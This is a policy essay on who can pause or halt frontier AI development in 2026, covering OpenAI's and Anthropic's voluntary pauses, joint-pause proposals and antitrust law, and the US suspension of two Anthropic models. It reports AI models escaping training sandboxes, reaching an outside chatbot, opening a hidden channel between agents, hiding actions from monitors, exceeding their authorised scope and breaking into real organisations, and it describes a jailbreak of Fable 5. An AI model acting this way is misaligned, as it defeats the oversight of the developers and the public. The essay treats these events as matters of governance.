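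OpenAI's safeguards were substantial. It isolated its test environments more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also set traps to test whether its models would try to break into the surrounding systems, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra in none. This may well have justified the restart, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough.

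On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. They found many, including previously unknown software flaws and a hidden channel for communicating with each other. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, in The Tribune, quotes the company as saying that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

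The public learned of the restart on 23 October. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), names no person or body that approved it. On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It said the company was still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI later said that the agents' attacks on its own systems form part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

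GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of OpenAI giving up something valuable. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as an example of a model the company was holding back to meet its safety standards. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether either body took part in any particular halt, and the company's August and September posts on the pauses don't mention the committee.

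The federal government could perhaps have required these halts from outside the companies, since it had forced the suspension of two Anthropic models in June. California has since tried to gain some control through the courts. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the OpenAI foundation and the company under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Any order Bonta wins would come long after the July attack.

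### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic tied its halts to test results. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required safeguards against theft and misuse. If tests showed that a model's capabilities called for the next level, Anthropic needed that level's safeguards in place before it could release the model. It also promised that if its models' capabilities grew faster than its safeguards improved, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

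Writing the trigger in advance has an advantage over deciding case by case, because staff don't yet know which model will meet it or what the company would lose by stopping. But under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and another company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, still made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. That version also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

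Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

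That reasoning has some merit, since in Carlsmith's example a country also had good reason to rush if its rival was rushing. But every developer can say the same about the others, and Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is. The exemption also applies when the race is close, so version 3.0 made the most likely weakness of self-regulation part of the policy.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be independent of the company's investors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow until it covered a majority of the board. The Trust could therefore replace directors who refused to halt dangerous work. It cannot order a halt itself, and replacing directors may take too long to stop a training run in time.

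The Trust's influence over the rules is also limited. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but did not need its agreement. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it acknowledged that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's investors had no such right two months later and had to rely on pressure.

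Anthropic still stopped some work under the weaker pledge. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber tests it had set up wrongly. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. The faulty tests dated back to April, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, stopped only after its models had harmed someone else.

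Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The company said the delay had nothing to do with any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. A company can evidently stop without a binding promise to do so. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have stopped sooner, or for longer, if its original promise had still been binding.

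### Speed, knowledge and access

The usual argument for letting developers decide when to halt is that they can act faster than a regulator, know more about their models, and have access to models nobody else has seen. The events of 2026 partly support each claim.

OpenAI introduced a rule under which its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An outside authority could not easily act that fast, since a regulator that first had to gather evidence and hold a hearing would take days at best.

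But a company can only react quickly to something it has noticed and taken seriously. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Staff had seen the message board in May without grasping its significance, and when other staff connected the suspicious activity to the cyber test in June, they let it continue. Bonta told the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. That is an allegation in a lawsuit, and ordinary confusion would explain the same events. Either way, OpenAI had better information than anyone else and missed its chance to call a halt.

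Developers partly control how much access outside evaluators get. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal messages under the programme for embedded evaluators that the company announced in November.

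OpenAI delayed its largest run, spent heavily on monitoring and withheld a model it had planned to sell. These decisions suggest that the halts were genuine, and they count against the prediction that commercial pressure would always win. But most of the pauses lasted weeks, and several followed an embarrassing incident, when stopping also protected the company's reputation. None tested whether a developer would stop for a year, or stop before an accident if doing so meant losing its lead.

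The public record is also skewed, because companies announce the halts they make but seldom the ones they consider and reject. The decision of 27 June became public only because the attack that followed was too serious to keep secret. There may be many similar decisions that turned out well, or that nobody has traced to any harm, and without knowing about them no one can estimate how often developers fail to halt when they should.

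### Who decides to restart

Both companies could also change the terms of their own halts. Anthropic rewrote its pledge in February, before the summer's incidents tested it. OpenAI rewrote its rules during a halt, and *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company told Axios on 18 August to expect a new Preparedness Framework. Revising a policy after an accident is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether a company improved a rule or relaxed it to resume work, because the company controls the evidence.

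OpenAI's promise to keep frontier models off the live internet during training also lacks a specific end condition. The company says it will maintain the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that it has not said what those improvements would be, so OpenAI can lift the restriction whenever it is satisfied.

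The need for speed justifies letting a developer stop its own work without asking anyone, but it is a poor reason to let the developer restart without outside approval. Once OpenAI had paused on 20 September, the emergency was largely over, and an outside evaluator could have checked the repairs before training resumed. The main drawback of waiting would have been losing ground to competitors. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has already complained about this disadvantage, saying that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

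## Joint pauses that depend on every developer's agreement

A joint pause would address OpenAI's complaint, because a developer that stopped would know its competitors had stopped too. People at several leading companies proposed some version of a joint pause in 2026. But if a pause requires every major developer's agreement, any one of them can veto it.

### Promises to stop if the others do

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark state the condition for a joint pause most clearly in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. They describe how AI is speeding up AI research and may eventually design its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. They want the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing. They write that, given a way for developers to check on each other, Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier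 also did so in a verifiable ...".

Suppose five developers each sincerely promise to stop if every other frontier developer verifiably stops. They all keep their word if all five stop, but also if none does, because nobody's condition has been met. If three stop, the remaining two can both continue, because neither has seen the other stop. A developer breaks the promise only by continuing after the other four have verifiably stopped. Even then, if a sixth frontier developer has promised nothing and keeps going, the five are free to continue as well.

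A pause can fail even if every promise is sincere and everyone agrees about the danger. A developer can also block it without openly refusing, by keeping out the inspectors who would verify what it is doing. Favaro and Clark admit that verification would be hard. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can learn to verify each other's restraint, but add that such arrangements took decades to build.

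They write that a credible pause must also specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they leave all three open and don't say who counts as near the frontier. Including more developers adds potential vetoes, but leaving any out may give the others a reason not to stop.

Anthropic's statement is a nonbinding forecast of what the company would do. The company made it a few months after dropping a firmer pledge to pause.

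### From pausing to pacing

In a memo, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for a stronger arrangement, an international body able to slow frontier progress. Such a body could hold a developer to a slowdown that the developer no longer supported. But governments would have to set it up and accept its decisions, and if it needed every member's consent to act, states would hold the vetoes instead of companies.

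In July, employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can't commit their employers to anything, but they can threaten to quit. Most of OpenAI's staff did so in 2023 to get the board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman, and staff could in principle use the same threat to enforce a pause.

Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that he saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

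His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company embeds a team of outside evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments. Amodei says pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This could work like a licence if companies had to wait for the confirmation, but under a voluntary plan they can go ahead without it.

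Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would restrict releases but not Amodei's main worry, the use of AI to build more AI. The three executives favored the idea of pacing but hadn't agreed on what it would restrict.

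In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". Unlike the June statement, this promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it applies only if Anthropic's leaders abandon a founding belief of the company, and they alone would decide whether they had.

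### What embedded evaluators can do

Anthropic began the first step on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details if the stakes justify it.

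The evaluators' main power is to publish. METR may report on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto its findings. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. The terms could have been worse, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

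Other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier do narrower investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so Anthropic can veto what they tell the public.

None of Anthropic's announced terms lets an evaluator such as METR stop a training run or a release. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only tell the public and rely on others to act.

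Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that they shouldn't hold equity in the firm they evaluate. METR goes further and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. This largely avoids Hamilton's worry about who pays. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do the assessments, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, although doing so after a critical report would look terrible.

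Evaluators could still make a joint pause easier to arrange. If every developer had a team like METR's, outsiders could confirm that each had stopped, and not knowing what the others were doing would no longer be a good excuse for continuing. Developers would first have to agree on what evaluators could disclose, since Anthropic treats information about training and computing power as commercially sensitive.

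### When an agreement to stop is illegal

Developers that agree to pause together may be breaking US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published in Lawfare, that a joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

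Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

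The risk depends on how the developers design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer stops working on it and notifies the others, which then stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The table compares three versions of this scheme against a legal duty to stop. The middle column follows Felstead.

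| Form of pause | Antitrust risk | What holds a developer that changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Only its reputation |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which triggers pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still significant | The contract, if a court would enforce it |
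| The developers sign an agreement with each other | High, and possibly illegal *per se* | The agreement, if a court would enforce it |
| A statute requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds | Largely none | The law |

Felstead finds that the commitments, verification and exit penalties that make a pause more reliable also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. This could matter even if no outsider sues, because courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract. A developer that regretted joining might argue that the pause violated antitrust law and leave, in effect regaining the veto it had given up.

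The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. In new guidelines, the agencies could explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. That would reassure developers, but it wouldn't stop state attorneys general from suing. An exemption passed by Congress could offer more protection, but it would only permit developers to agree, so any of them could still refuse.

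A law requiring developers to stop would remove each developer's veto and most of the antitrust risk, since companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. A lawful government order to each developer would presumably have the same effect. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, which could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion, and would prefer a narrow one with strict conditions.

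### The White House Accord

The agreement the companies did sign contains no promise to pause. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting but didn't sign.

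The one-page text commits each company to four layers of checks. The company must monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team must make sure this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must also assess it. An independent committee of the board must receive everyone's reports and ensure that "any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

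Fixing a serious problem might well require a halt, but the accord leaves that decision to the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Instead, the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. This is perhaps why Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord also largely avoids the antitrust problem, because the signatories haven't agreed to produce less.

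Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without explaining how it would work.

The accord may still be useful. OpenAI, which Bores had accused of trying to defeat mandatory outside audits, has now accepted outside audits in principle, although voluntary ones are easier to accept. The signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, a company could no longer drop the audits at will, but it would still decide for itself whether bad audit results warranted a halt.

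### Whose interests a pause would serve

Critics suspect that companies calling for restraint are advertising. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing a week before it raised the idea of a coordinated pause. It was then the most valuable AI developer, at $965bn, and some observers wondered whether it wanted to build excitement before the listing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had already accused the company of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning an attempt to get rules that serve its interests. In September Anthropic was still preparing to list.

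The timing is weak evidence. AI companies raise money so often that almost any date would look suspicious, and telling investors that your main product should improve more slowly is an unlikely way to attract them. The larger concern is that a listing would add many shareholders who stand to lose from a halt, which may make an earlier voluntary promise harder to keep.

A better argument for the critics is that a pause for everyone keeps the leading developers ahead. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That benefits whoever is ahead, and companies further back have reason to resent it. This doesn't make a pause a bad idea, since the leaders are unlikely to accept one that takes away their lead.

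Defenders can reply that a company asking for an outside authority over itself is offering to give up a veto, which is true of some of the proposals. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with a draft bill on testing frontier models, Amodei argued that government should have the power to intervene when a company deploys a dangerous system. His November essay outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would also pace the frontier and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents this as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws, which counts against the idea that he wants one weak national rule.

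But the reply doesn't cover the conditional pause in Anthropic's June statement or the plan for companies to coordinate among themselves. Both leave every developer free to refuse. Until a legislature acts, Anthropic's support for a law doesn't bind the company, just as its forecast didn't. TheZvi adds that Anthropic races to build more capable models so that other developers will copy its safety practices, and that this encourages them to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks the strategy has worked overall.

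Others object to what the proposed authority would control. Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, complained that the June essay focused on deployment, and argued that the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI. The speed limits Amodei proposed in November would at least apply to development.

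## The US suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous deployments. Within days, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Officials had first asked the company to act voluntarily, and it refused, but it could not veto the order. The halt may have been a mistake, and nobody outside the executive branch could review it before it took effect.

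### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was available to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look dangerous.

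Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Amodei had a series of tense calls with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a summary of Politico's reporting by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Fortune (2026), also drawing on Politico, reports that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable off the market.

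Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, "until further notice", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had disabled the models for everyone worldwide, including Americans, whose use remained lawful.

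On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable in place. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and users began to regain access to Fable on 1 July.

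### How an export licence became a halt

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict what US companies may send abroad. Two features of these rules let BIS use them to restrict a product sold domestically. Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. BIS can also send a company an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice that it now needs a licence, which takes effect immediately and without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

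The letter cited two provisions. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first an odd choice because it deals with military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the order covered every foreign national. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the act's interagency and public notice process for identifying such technology.

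It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Lawyers have discussed at least three possibilities:

| What might count as the export | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make up the model | Foreign staff who work with the weights | The weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model |
| Answers that help someone develop a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks | Foreign users who receive those answers | The letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers |
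| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules |

An order as broad as Lutnick's seems to need the last of these. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of US technology. Rozenshtein points out that this suggests members thought existing law didn't cover it. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. That is also possible but laborious, and the rules don't treat sharing that version as a deemed export.

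Loveless, an export attorney, defends the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. He argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of technology with both civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. Rozenshtein also calls the legal framework plausible on its face.

Anthropic complied the same evening, so the order worked whether or not it was lawful. A company threatened with criminal penalties can't safely keep selling a product while it waits for a court to rule. Any ruling would have come after most of the damage to Anthropic's business.

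Export law is still a strange basis for a power to halt AI. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The order also did not forbid training, so Anthropic's American staff could have built a more capable successor while the public version was switched off. It did keep foreign staff from using the models, and Rozenshtein warns that such controls could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem.

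### Notice, reasons and a way back

Anthropic knew from the calls that officials were unhappy, but it got almost no formal notice. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The letter told Anthropic to apply for a licence from the department that had just imposed the requirement. The House members asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access, and who in the administration would decide.

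At a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said an "is informed" letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review export licence applications. Stopping Fable therefore took fewer officials than approving a licence for one foreign customer would have. That makes sense in an emergency if someone else reviews the decision soon afterwards. In this case, though, Lutnick imposed the halt, set the terms for ending it and decided when Anthropic had met them.

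### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's version, which Rozenshtein recounts. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a user could *jailbreak* Fable (get around its safeguards) and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

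Anthropic says the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic also says it tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that particular ability from anyone.

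But Anthropic tested only what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable, and a more determined attacker might have got more. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable is the same model underneath, and its safeguards keep that ability from the public, so officials have reason to worry when somebody gets past them, even if the first example is trivial. Anthropic replies that the jailbreak only reached its "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that Fable refuses as a precaution, but this is the assessment of the company whose models were suspended.

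Other evidence mostly supports Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, for such work. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But strong safeguards can still have a flaw, the government may have unpublished evidence, and Amazon had little reason to invent a problem because it had money at stake in Anthropic. Still, on the public evidence, the suspension looks more like a false halt than a justified one, at least after the first few days.

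### What Anthropic agreed to

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic in his letter of 30 June as the basis for lifting the controls. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet these commitments.

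Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming as well, so users went on paying a small price after the halt ended. The company's own announcement listed broader promises to the government:

- early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them
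- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- research teams for shared priorities and a "significant compute allocation", meaning computing power for government tests
- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for frontier developers

Several of these seem useful, and Anthropic says they partly continue earlier work, so the government may not have demanded them all. But computing power for government research has no obvious connection to one jailbreak. Fortune notes that open hostility with the administration could also have hindered Anthropic's stock market listing. An official who alone decides when a halt ends can ask for things he couldn't have obtained under any rule, and the company will find it hard to refuse.

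### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody outside can read

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without receiving an order. It had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June, but officials who had seen its plans asked for a limited preview first. OpenAI then restricted the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the process wasn't quite what OpenAI thought optimal. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

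On paper, developers take part in such reviews by choice. Trump's executive order of 2 June, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it to be mandatory.

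The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress article, calls the export controls ten days later a stark contradiction of that promise. Strictly speaking, they didn't contradict it, because the order rules out a new licensing power only under that section and leaves agencies' existing powers alone. But a developer who read the order as a promise that the government wouldn't stop a release would have been badly misled.

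Conner argues that these steps amount to "de facto licensing", in which the president decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. No law required OpenAI to agree to the preview, but it did so two weeks after Anthropic had refused a similar request and lost its two newest products. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they don't follow the order's pathway.

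It is less clear whether every developer now needs permission. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that outsiders still couldn't tell which models the framework covered, who could see it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. One forced withdrawal and one delayed launch make it risky for a developer to refuse the government, but they don't establish what officials will require next time.

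### The objection from an unchecked official

Critics of the suspension complained that the government had replaced the developer's veto with the discretion of a few officials, though they had little reason to defend the veto itself. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, US developers' flagship products "can be suspended with little warning". Companies can prepare for a strict rule if they know about it in advance, but the developer learned of this one at 5:21 on a Friday and could do little about it.

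The lack of published criteria also makes it easier to single out a company. In *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that the executive order's undefined threshold for a covered model, together with the government's part in choosing trusted partners, could lead to "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Conner describes two hypothetical cases in which officials would have a stake in their own decisions. In one, an administration gives the latest models to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to its Democratic counterpart. In the other, an administration blocks a model while a rival in which the president's family has invested goes ahead.

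Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration after refusing earlier in the year to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The Pentagon then tried to label it a "supply chain risk", which the digital rights group EFF says would have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars if a court hadn't issued a preliminary injunction. EFF sees the export controls as part of the same campaign. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this reading by responding to the controls with celebration of the Pentagon's earlier decision to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

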